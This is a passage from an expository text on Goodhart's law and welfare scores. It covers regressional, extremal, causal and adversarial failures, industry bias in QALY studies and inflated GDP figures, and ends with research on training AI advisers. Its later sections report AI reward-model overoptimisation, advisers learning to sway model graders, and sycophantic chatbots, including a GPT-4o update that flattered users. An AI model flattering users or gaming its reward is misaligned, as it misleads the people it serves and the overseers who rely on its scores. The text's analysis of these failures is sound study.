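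The UN group describes several ways to set the weights in advance. Statisticians can take them from patterns in the data, but if ten indicators all rise and fall with income, this method gives income a large weight even though nobody decided that it mattered most. Equal weights are easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or the public can discuss what the weights should be, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers put the question. Analysts can also estimate weights from people's preferences or from life satisfaction surveys. If a survey suggested that cutting loneliness by one percentage point raised average satisfaction as much as an extra £90 of income per resident would, the council should open the centres, but it would then be relying on life satisfaction and the value judgments that come with it.

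Fleurbaey doubts that a society whose members disagree about justice could agree on one set of weights, so he wants statisticians to publish several headline numbers, each with its own dashboard. An egalitarian number would track the living conditions of the worst-off, and a utilitarian one would add up satisfaction. A meritocratic number would compare the prospects of people from different backgrounds, and a libertarian one would measure how much of their market income people keep after tax. If the community centres scored better on all four, the councillors could approve them without agreeing about justice. If a council tax rise to pay for the centres made them score worse on the libertarian number alone, the councillors would know they had to debate the tax.

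## What happens to a welfare score when people aim at it

Most of the analysts in the examples so far had nothing to gain from a particular result, but a drug company that needs its medicine to cost less than £35,000 per QALY does, and so does a local official whose promotion depends on economic growth. When such people can influence a score, it may rise without any improvement in the welfare it is meant to measure.

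Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while working at the Bank of England. British policymakers had tried to steer the economy by a statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held. The relationship had looked stable for years but broke down soon after they began to rely on it. Goodhart concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the same period that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors.

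*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways a measure can fail when people aim at it. They may choose options that score well partly because of measurement error, push the score beyond the range where it tracked the goal, change something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, or game the measure. The remedies differ, so anyone judging a welfare score needs to know which of these is happening.

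### Picking the highest score

Selecting on error, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, doesn't require anyone to cheat. Suppose an AI adviser scores a large number of possible programmes and recommends the one with the highest score. Each score contains some error:

score = true value + error

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow an identical curve, independent of the values. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since values and errors vary equally, on average half of any programme's score is true value and half is error.

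The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the best-scoring of ten programmes scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. The highest of 1,000 draws is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best-scoring of 1,000 programmes scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Searching through more programmes still helps, but the winner's score overstates its value by 2.3 instead of 1.1. A perfect checker would have found a programme worth about 3.2 among the same 1,000.

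*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, says this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because we can correct for it with Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what we expected beforehand. Its example is choosing basketball players by height alone. For a welfare score, the correction means moving each result towards the average for similar programmes, and further when the evidence is weak.

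Suppose programmes like the befriending scheme raise life satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. A small trial, with a standard error of 0.2, reports a gain of 0.5 points for one scheme. A large trial, with a standard error of 0.05, reports a gain of 0.3 for another. The share of each surprise that we should believe is

0.1² ÷ (0.1² + standard error²)

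This is 20% for the small trial and 80% for the large one. The best estimates are 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18 for the first scheme and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The correction keeps the estimates from being inflated, but it can't recover the value lost by choosing with an imperfect score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider that loss unavoidable.

### When a few errors are enormous

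If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. In practice they do happen, for example when someone misplaces a decimal point or builds a model in which patients live decades longer than any doctor expects. Suppose one analysis in a hundred contains a mistake that adds 10 to the score, and everything else stays the same. The table shows the average score and value of the winning programme.

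| Programmes compared | Score, ordinary errors | Value, ordinary errors | Score, with rare mistakes | Value, with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 programmes, about ten contain a serious mistake, and these take the top ten places. The adviser is in effect choosing among those ten, so the winner is worth no more than the best of any ten programmes. Increasing the number of programmes from ten to 1,000 has quadrupled the winner's score but added almost nothing to its value.

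Errors in welfare scores can be very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the sum of true value and error, and shows that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors follow a bell curve. But if the errors follow a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, and their tail is thicker than that of the true values, then among the highest scorers, true value falls as the score rises. Programmes with enormous errors fill the top places on the shortlist, while excellent programmes tend to score just above the cut-off.

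Bayes' rule still works here if the analyst knows how often enormous errors occur, but few analysts do. A simpler protection is to check the top-scoring programme's inputs by hand and to distrust any score far above what similar programmes have achieved.

### Plans unlike anything in the data

A score can also fail because someone uses it outside the range of cases that justified it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Suppose researchers survey people who volunteer for between one and five hours a week. They find that life satisfaction rises by about 0.04 points for each extra hour, and a straight line fits the data well. An adviser looking for the highest score recommends 20 hours a week, which the line predicts will raise satisfaction by more than 0.8 points. But if the true gain is

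0.06 × hours − 0.003 × hours²

it peaks at 0.3 points for 10 hours and falls to zero at 20, because volunteers have less time for sleep, family and paid work. Between one and five hours, the curve is close enough to a straight line that the survey would hardly reveal the difference.

In other cases the relationship changes abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. A life satisfaction scale has a similar limit, since someone who already answers 10 can't report an improvement. GDP tracked Irish residents' incomes much better before multinational companies moved their patents to Ireland. An evaluator can guard against both kinds of failure by checking whether the programme resembles those in the original data, and by treating the score as a guess if it doesn't.

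### Acting on something that only accompanies welfare

In causal Goodhart, someone changes something that is correlated with welfare but does little to cause it. Suppose members of sports clubs are 0.4 points more satisfied with their lives than non-members, and a council buys memberships for 1,000 residents. If membership caused the whole gap, the council would gain 400 WELLBYs a year. But if healthy people are both more satisfied and more likely to join, and health accounts for 0.3 points of the gap, the council gains only 100.

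The purchase also makes club membership a weaker sign of welfare, because the new members are less healthy than the old ones were when they joined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns of the same problem in reward models, which might favour longer answers because length and quality often go together.

A randomised trial, like the one in the befriending example, would have shown the council the smaller effect.

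### When the people behind the numbers respond

The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves people with goals of their own. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

Suppose a charity's funding depends on its befriending scheme raising average life satisfaction by at least 0.4 points. Of 100 members, 70 stay and gain 0.5 points each, while 30 leave early and lose 0.2 each. The average gain is 0.29. If the charity surveys only the people who come to the final meeting, it reports a gain of 0.5 and keeps its funding. Nobody has falsified an answer, and the organisers may believe that people who left don't count.

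Gaming can use any of the other mechanisms. For example, the charity could run twenty small schemes and publish only the best result, or recruit people who were about to recover anyway. Better statistics help less against gaming than against the other mechanisms, because the people being scored can adjust to each new rule.

### QALYs and the companies that pay for them

Manufacturers have a strong reason to want a low cost per QALY, because health services and insurers use it to decide what to buy. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 494 studies published up to 2001, which reported 1,433 cost-per-QALY ratios. The median was about $13,000 in studies funded by industry and $27,000 in studies with other known funding.

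Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, repeated the exercise with 8,192 studies published between 1976 and 2021. In the 2,437 studies that industry had funded, in part or in full, 78% of results fell below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% in the others. After adjusting for differences such as the disease and the type of study, they found that the odds of a result below $50,000 were about twice as high with industry funding, and the odds of a result below $150,000 were more than three times as high.

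Among treatments that improved health but cost more, industry-funded studies reported costs per QALY 33% lower on average than other studies. If the arthritis treatment's £32,500 came from a study biased by this average amount, the unbiased figure would be about £48,500.

The gap could arise without distorted analysis, because companies may abandon products that look like poor value, or pay for studies only when they expect good results. But Xie and Zhou also found that industry-funded studies had costs per QALY 35% lower when they were based on a mathematical model, which often projects costs and health far into the future. Studies based on data from a single trial showed no significant difference. If companies were simply funding better products, we might expect a gap in both kinds of study. However, the trial-based group was much smaller, and its results are compatible with a moderate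 gap in either direction.

Industry-funded studies were more likely than other studies to report favourable results, even among studies rated middle or top for quality. The lowest-rated group was the only one without a significant difference.

A more direct test is to compare two teams' analyses of the same medicine. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) does this for 73 uses of cancer medicines that companies submitted to a Canadian review body between 2011 and 2018. For each use, independent economists adjusted the company's model and gave a low and a high estimate of the cost per QALY. The companies' estimates averaged about C$134,000, while the economists' low and high estimates averaged C$166,000 and C$365,000.

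The company's cost per QALY fell within the economists' range in only 19 cases and below it in all the others. At a threshold of C$100,000 per QALY, 25 of the 73 uses were good value on the companies' estimates, but only 16 on the economists' low estimates and 4 on their high ones. The economists could have been too harsh, but Saluja and colleagues think this unlikely because different independent researchers worked on different medicines. *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) cites an earlier study of NICE in which university teams also estimated higher costs per QALY than manufacturers did.

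The two sides in Canada mostly agreed about costs and disagreed about how much health the medicines produced. The economists criticised the time horizon in 50 of the 73 cases, usually because the model followed patients for longer than they could plausibly survive. Some models had a small group of patients still alive after 30 or 40 years. Even a few such survivors raise the score a lot. If 5% of patients live an extra 30 years at a health weight of 0.7, they add 0.05 × 30 × 0.7 = 1.05 QALYs per patient treated before discounting, even if the other 95% gain nothing. Trials usually end after a few years, so nobody can check the projection against long-term data when the company submits it.

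If analysts adjusted their models until the result fell below a threshold, we would also expect a cluster of results just below it. The evidence for such a cluster is limited. Bell and colleagues found 262 results between $20,000 and $50,000 per QALY and only 155 between $50,000 and $100,000, although the second range is wider. But half of all results were below $20,000, so the number of results was already falling as the cost per QALY rose. They suggest that the drop above $50,000 could reflect biased modelling or unpublished bad results, but could also be the true distribution. Neither review counted results in bands narrow enough to show a cluster.

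Companies can also legally meet a threshold by setting the price. Jena and Philipson (2013), in *Endogenous cost-effectiveness analysis and health care technology adoption*, point out that the costs in these calculations are prices chosen by firms, not production costs. The cost per QALY therefore partly reflects the threshold. Suppose the arthritis treatment replaces care costing £72,000 and gains 0.86 QALYs. At a threshold of £30,000, the company can charge up to £97,800. At the £35,000 that NICE has allowed since April 2026, it can charge up to £102,100 for the same medicine. In a small comparison, *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* found that 12 of 13 decisions under the old range had ratios within that range, and 10 of 12 decisions under the new range had ratios within the new one.

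Aiming at a threshold can be good for patients. If a company cuts its price from £110,000 to £97,800 to get under the threshold, the cost per QALY really falls, and the health service saves the difference. A result just under a threshold is therefore more worrying when the company got there by changing the model than by cutting the price.

Analysts can also choose the threshold. According to a study summarised on the blog Healthcare Economist, nearly 44% of studies that named a threshold in the 1990s used $50,000 per QALY and none used $150,000. By 2021, about 14% used $50,000 and about 26% used $150,000. Industry-funded studies tended to cite higher thresholds. An adviser who calls something "cost-effective" without naming a threshold may have chosen one that makes the claim true.

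### Growth figures and night-time light

Governments compile their own GDP figures, and many of them want to report fast growth. Satellite measurements of light at night provide an outside check, because light increases as people build, travel and consume more. For countries with poor statistics, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, recommend giving roughly equal weight to official growth and the growth predicted from lights. If the official figure is 6% and the prediction from lights is 4%, the best estimate is about 5%.

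Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared how much GDP growth governments reported for a given increase in night-time light. Authoritarian governments reported more than democracies did, and the results suggest that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An authoritarian government whose economy grew 4% a year would then report 5.4%, and after 20 years its reported GDP would be about 30% too high.

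In a 2018 draft, Martinez reported that differences in economic structure, electrification, urbanisation and statistical capacity did not explain the gap. This helps answer the objection that autocracies may have more economic activity that gives off little light. He also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Economic structure is unlikely to change at just those times. He told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy in an interview that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, and absent from areas such as international trade, where other countries' records would expose it.

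These averages across many countries and years don't show that any particular government falsified a figure, and a light reading for one country in one year is too noisy to show whether it did. The temptation to overstate growth also exists in democracies. A working paper by Chan and others reports that in democracies, overstating growth by 1% is associated with a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government.

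China shows what happens to GDP figures when officials' careers depend on them. For decades the Communist Party has set growth targets for local governments and considered growth when promoting officials. Local statistics offices report to the officials whose performance they measure. For years, the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national figure. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials in the province had falsified economic data for several years.

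Lyu, Wang and colleagues, in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (2018), found that far more Chinese local governments just met their growth targets than just missed them. National statisticians know that local figures are inflated and reduce them before adding them up. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), used tax records and other data that local officials are less able to influence. They estimated that the reductions had been too small since the financial crisis, and that true growth was nearly two percentage points a year lower than the official figure.

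Besides falsifying data, officials borrowed heavily to build roads, factories and housing, some of which people needed and some of which stood empty. All of this construction correctly counted towards GDP. Satellites detect light from useful and useless factories alike, so the night-light test can find false growth but not wasteful growth.

### Life satisfaction and the question before it

Someone can change an average life satisfaction score without changing anybody's life or falsifying any answers. From 2008, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans a day some political questions, then asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. In January 2009 it began leaving out the political questions for a randomly chosen half of its respondents, which turned the poll into an experiment.

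Economist Angus Deaton's *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012) found that people who had just answered the political questions rated their lives roughly 0.6 points lower than people who had not, only a little less than the effect of being unemployed. The questions were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from the two groups having different lives.

At the British Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, 0.6 points is worth £7,800 per person per year. If the befriending scheme's evaluators asked about politics in the first survey but not in the last, they could report twice the benefit in the earlier example even if the scheme had no effect. A comparison group that answers the same questionnaires at the same times removes this error, because the change in questions raises both groups' scores. National averages have no comparison group, so readers should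 check whether the questionnaire changed before they credit a government with an improvement.

There is little evidence on whether people deliberately manipulate life satisfaction scores, because they have had little reason to. Governments publish national averages, and some use them to appraise projects, but officials' budgets and promotions have hardly ever depended on them. The absence of known manipulation is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the scores would be if officials had more to gain from raising them.

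Respondents could also game the score. If residents learned that councils with low life satisfaction receive more money, some might report less satisfaction than they feel. If a tenth of them lowered their answers by two points, the average would fall by 0.2. Satisfaction is easier to misreport than income because nobody can look up how satisfied someone really is. When a charity surveys the people it helps, grateful participants may instead overstate their satisfaction because they think the charity wants high scores.

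### Targets that worked

Aiming at a measure doesn't always defeat its purpose. In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for hospitals in England, published performance ratings and threatened the jobs of managers whose hospitals did badly. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. The share who waited longer fell from about 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004.

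Propper, Sutton and colleagues, in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, where managers did not face the same threats. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland. In later work, the same team found little sign that English hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other care.

Some hospitals and ambulance services also gamed their targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances because the four-hour clock started only when a patient came through the door. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit.

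Even so, the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), found a large cluster of patients leaving emergency departments just before the limit. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. Doctors also admitted more patients, probably including some who didn't need a bed, and this raised costs. But deaths among affected patients fell by about 14%, apparently because they were treated sooner.

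So a target can distort a measure and still do more good than harm, just as choosing among 1,000 programmes gave a misleading score but a better programme. Manheim and Garrabrant also accept that a weaker link between measure and goal doesn't mean people end up worse off.

Hospital waiting times were in some ways better targets than welfare scores. Patients care about the wait itself, and hospitals could shorten most waits only by treating people faster. Patients also knew how long they had waited, so hospitals that falsified records risked being caught. A QALY total is much harder for patients to check. A company can raise it without any patient noticing by changing an assumption about survival in 2050.

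### Signs that someone has aimed at a score

Someone checking another person's score can look for signs that the person aimed at it. The easiest sign to test for is a cluster of results just on the right side of a limit. Suppose an agency has approved or rejected 48 medicines whose reported cost per QALY was within £5,000 of its threshold, and 40 were just below it and eight just above. Chance is a very poor explanation, since a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 times if each medicine were equally likely to fall on either side. The next step is to find out how the 40 came to be below the threshold. If the companies cut their prices, the threshold worked as intended.

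Another sign is that the improvement is concentrated in parts of the score that outsiders can't check, such as public investment in autocracies' accounts or the later years of a survival model. An evaluator can measure how much the result depends on those parts. In the earlier example, a cancer medicine gained 0.3 QALYs for an extra £15,000, and the severity modifier brought its cost down to about £29,400 per QALY. Suppose patients gained 0.12 of those QALYs during the trial, and the company's model projects the other 0.18 afterwards. If the evaluator counts only half of the projected gain, the total is 0.21 QALYs, or 0.357 after the modifier, and the cost rises to about £42,000 per QALY, so the recommendation depends on the projected years.

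A score that moves away from a similar measure is also suspicious, especially if nobody gains from raising the second measure. Night-time light has served as the second measure for GDP. For a charity reporting higher life satisfaction, it could be how many people come back, or how often they see their doctor about depression. The check becomes less reliable if funders start rewarding the second measure too.

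Growth figures were exaggerated most often when governments had most to gain. A score deserves a closer look if it improved just before a funding decision, or just after a change in the questionnaire, the comparison group or the people surveyed. Applying the old and new methods to the same data shows how much of the improvement came from the change in method.

An evaluator can't tell from the winning score alone whether it was selected for its error, so they have to ask how many options, models or subgroups the adviser tried before reporting it. In the earlier example, a score of 4.6 means a true value of 2.3 on average, whether it was the best of 1,000 programmes or the only score anyone calculated. But 4.6 would be astonishing if only one programme had been scored, so the evaluator should in that case suspect a serious mistake before believing it.

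## Using a welfare score to grade or train an AI adviser

The developers of an AI adviser can use a welfare score to grade its finished advice, or reward the model during training whenever its advice scores well. Training can search for ways to raise a score more thoroughly than any drug company's analysts could, because a computer can compare many thousands of answers and keep whatever scores highest. For either use, the developers could get the score by surveying people some weeks after they received the advice, having a language model predict how satisfied they will be, or asking them straight away whether they liked the answer.

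### Asking people weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population, who each chose to focus on their health, career or relationships. Participants filled in the same wellbeing questionnaires before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

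The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, participants discussed a problem of their choice with the chatbot. These groups covered every combination of three factors: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether the chatbot had access to the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked to the same model about their hobbies.

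At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Most people followed the advice even when the problem was serious or the advice would be hard to reverse. Access to personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two choices made no clear difference.

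The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the ONS questions, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so the advice had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies.

That result is weaker evidence against the advice than it looks, because it doesn't rule out a benefit that would easily justify the cost. Combined scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. If this one does, the top of the interval, 0.04, is comparable to about 0.08 points on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a 0.08-point gain that lasted only a month would be worth almost £90 per person, far more than a 20-minute chatbot conversation costs to provide.

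The study does show how a less careful evaluation could go wrong. Participants who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, and rated its value about a point higher on a five-point scale. A company could publish these figures as proof that its adviser works. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by at least as much, and their ratings were higher by the same amount. Perhaps following any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who were ready to change followed more suggestions and also felt better.

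Every group in the trial had a conversation, so we can't tell whether either kind of conversation is better than none. Participants had one conversation each with one model, and they self-reported whether they had followed the advice. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, which would have reached just under 1% of participants, so we can learn little from the results about unfiltered chatbots or people in crisis.

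### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its adviser raises life satisfaction more than the old one. For a trial that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the usual formula is

people per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of 0.1 points, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 × 400, or about 6,300, people per version. Surveying people both before and after the conversation reduces this number, because the analyst can adjust for how satisfied each person already was. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people.

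| Difference in life satisfaction | People per version | People per version, allowing for earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 170 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 25,000 | 13,000 |

The institute paid participants at least £12 an hour. At that rate, a trial with 6,300 people per version would cost about £150,000 in payments alone if each person took an hour in total. The trial would still be worth running for a popular chatbot, because a gain of 0.1 points for a million users over a year is worth £1.3 billion at the Treasury's value.

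Asking many questions instead of one also helps, because random fluctuations in the answers partly cancel out. Luettgau and colleagues compared about 1,000 people whose chatbot could see their personal details with a similar number whose chatbot couldn't. They did no formal sample size calculation, but could still detect that this access improved wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 on the combined score. However, the Treasury's £13,000 applies to life satisfaction, so nobody can say what 0.05 is worth on a score that mixes questions about mood, sleep, anxiety and jobs. The score's weights came from statistical patterns in the answers, like the weights the UN group warned about for dashboards.

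Longer trials have mostly measured other things. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot every day for five days. Some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that knew their survey answers, and the rest had one with no personal information. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations after correcting for multiple outcomes. That difference would be 0.6 points on a life satisfaction scale, which is nearly the effect of losing a job and too large to expect from a week of advice.

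Akbulut and colleagues also summarise a trial by Kirk and others, in which a chatbot's memory of past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. Ibrahim and others found that repeated exposure to a flattering AI affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. These trials suggest that a developer who surveys users only about their mood could miss changes in their relationships with other people.

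Follow-ups are much less useful for training an adviser than for comparing versions of it. Suppose two people get different advice, and one person's is better by 0.1 points of life satisfaction. Because life satisfaction varies so much for other reasons, the person with the better advice will report the higher score only about 51.4% of the time. A model learning from such pairs would receive the wrong signal almost as often as the right one. The managers choosing between a cancer medicine and a therapy service have a worse problem, since they will choose only once and can't observe what the other option would have done.

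This score is harder to game than the others because an adviser can't directly alter what people write in a survey three weeks later. But it can influence how they judge their lives. If it persuaded unhappily married people to expect less from marriage, their ratings might rise although their marriages were no better. Random assignment would not reveal this, because the advice would have caused the higher ratings.

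### Having a model predict the score

A language model can estimate someone's life satisfaction in seconds, which would solve the cost problem if the estimates were accurate. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimates on World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The study gave four models details of each person, such as income, health, employment and country, and compared the predicted life satisfaction with the person's own rating.

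The language models' predictions of life satisfaction were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each characteristic. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people in the same survey. But a language model is most useful where there is no survey, and the language models' predictions were worse for poorer countries with less internet access. All the methods made their largest errors for people with low satisfaction, whom it is most important for a welfare score to identify, and the language models did especially badly there.

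An adviser's grade depends on how much a programme would change people's satisfaction. If a model rates everyone a point too low, both before and after the programme, the estimated change is still right, but it will be wrong if the model misjudges how much income or education matters. The four models understated the effects of income and a sense of freedom, and overstated the harm of unemployment and bad health. Three of them also gave education much more weight than the survey supports.

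Suppose a cash grant would raise recipients' satisfaction by 0.3 points and a college course would raise it by 0.2. A scorer that understates the effect of income by a third and overstates the effect of education by half would put the grant at 0.2 and the course at 0.3. An adviser would get a lower score for correctly recommending the grant. Surveying more people would not help, because the same error appears in every prediction.

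The models also made countries look too similar. After allowing for people's circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, it typically ranged from 0.5 below to 0.5 above. The models put Mexico, Colombia and Peru around the American level or below it, although people there are much more satisfied than their circumstances suggest. In the predictions, income also mattered about equally in rich and poor countries, whereas the survey shows a much stronger link in poor ones. An aid agency using such a scorer would undervalue cash for the poorest countries.

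To test how the models reach their predictions, the researchers gave them made-up research on invented influences, such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur for a companion. One influence supposedly raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. The researchers then described people whose characteristics were worded somewhere between the two and were not covered by the made-up research. Three of the models' predictions shifted smoothly with the wording, and the shift reversed when the researchers swapped which influence was good and which was bad. Predictions from the fourth model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

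A scoring model may reasonably use the evidence it is given, but anyone who writes the text it reads can influence the score. An adviser under training could learn to make its recommendations sound like well-supported programmes without making them any better. A human evaluator can reduce this risk by extracting the facts, such as how many people benefit and by how much, and giving the scorer only those.

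All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the exact errors are probably out of date. The test is easy to repeat. An evaluator can take a survey or trial published after a model's training data ends and check whether the model predicts the results better than a simple regression does. The same approach works for QALYs, using NICE appraisals published after that date. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that giving a model research findings from under-represented countries improved its predictions substantially but did not close the gap.

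People can make the predictions instead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others experienced in giving advice to compare replies to 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline. Without knowing which replies came from AI, the judges ranked those by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except flattery, and small changes in the wording of the question altered the rankings.

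These judges rated only the text of the advice, and nobody found out whether it worked. Their ratings are compatible with the British trial, where GPT-4o's advice had no detectable lasting effect, because advice can be better than a Reddit comment and still change very little. An expert's prediction of long-term benefit is also a proxy, and needs to be checked against later outcomes just as a language model's does.

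### Asking users whether they liked the answer

The easiest signal to collect is immediate approval, and developers already train models on it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

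A standard reward model gives each answer a score, and the scores are related to people's choices by

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If training led a language model to always give the higher-scoring answer, the model would flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred frankness.

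People who ask for a summary or a recipe can usually tell at once whether the answer is what they wanted. But as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), people now ask chatbots about relationships and hard decisions, where the answer they would like to hear is often not the one that would help them most. Someone who asks whether to leave their husband may not know for years whether the advice was good.

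Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI systems tell people they are right. They gave 11 widely used models questions about personal problems, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

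In an example from HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), someone found no bins in a park and hung their rubbish on a tree. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think they were in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those disputes also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who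 had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. HealthDay reports that they judged the flattering and critical AI to be objective equally often. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but neither that nor a more neutral tone reduced its effect on them. A company that trained its adviser on approval would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

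The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference between flattery and criticism came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more humble. The researchers also measured what people intended just after reading the advice, not what they did later.

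They didn't measure life satisfaction either, and flattery might raise it. Suppose a woman holds a party without inviting her younger sister, and a chatbot assures her that this was reasonable. Her life satisfaction rises by 0.1 points and she doesn't apologise, while her sister's falls by 0.3. A developer who surveys only users will record a gain of 0.1, although the sisters' combined score fell by 0.2. Choosing whose ratings to count is a built-in value judgment here too, and a chatbot company will usually have ratings only from its customers.

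According to Lambert, an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that it agreed with and encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update. Lambert says this kind of behaviour can arise when the people who choose between answers give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy.

### What happens as training continues

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2022, measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those choices. Then they optimised a language model's answers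 against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far it moved the language model's answers from its original ones. They called this distance *d*, and for large *n* it is close to √(ln *n* − 1). The average gold score of the chosen answers followed the curve

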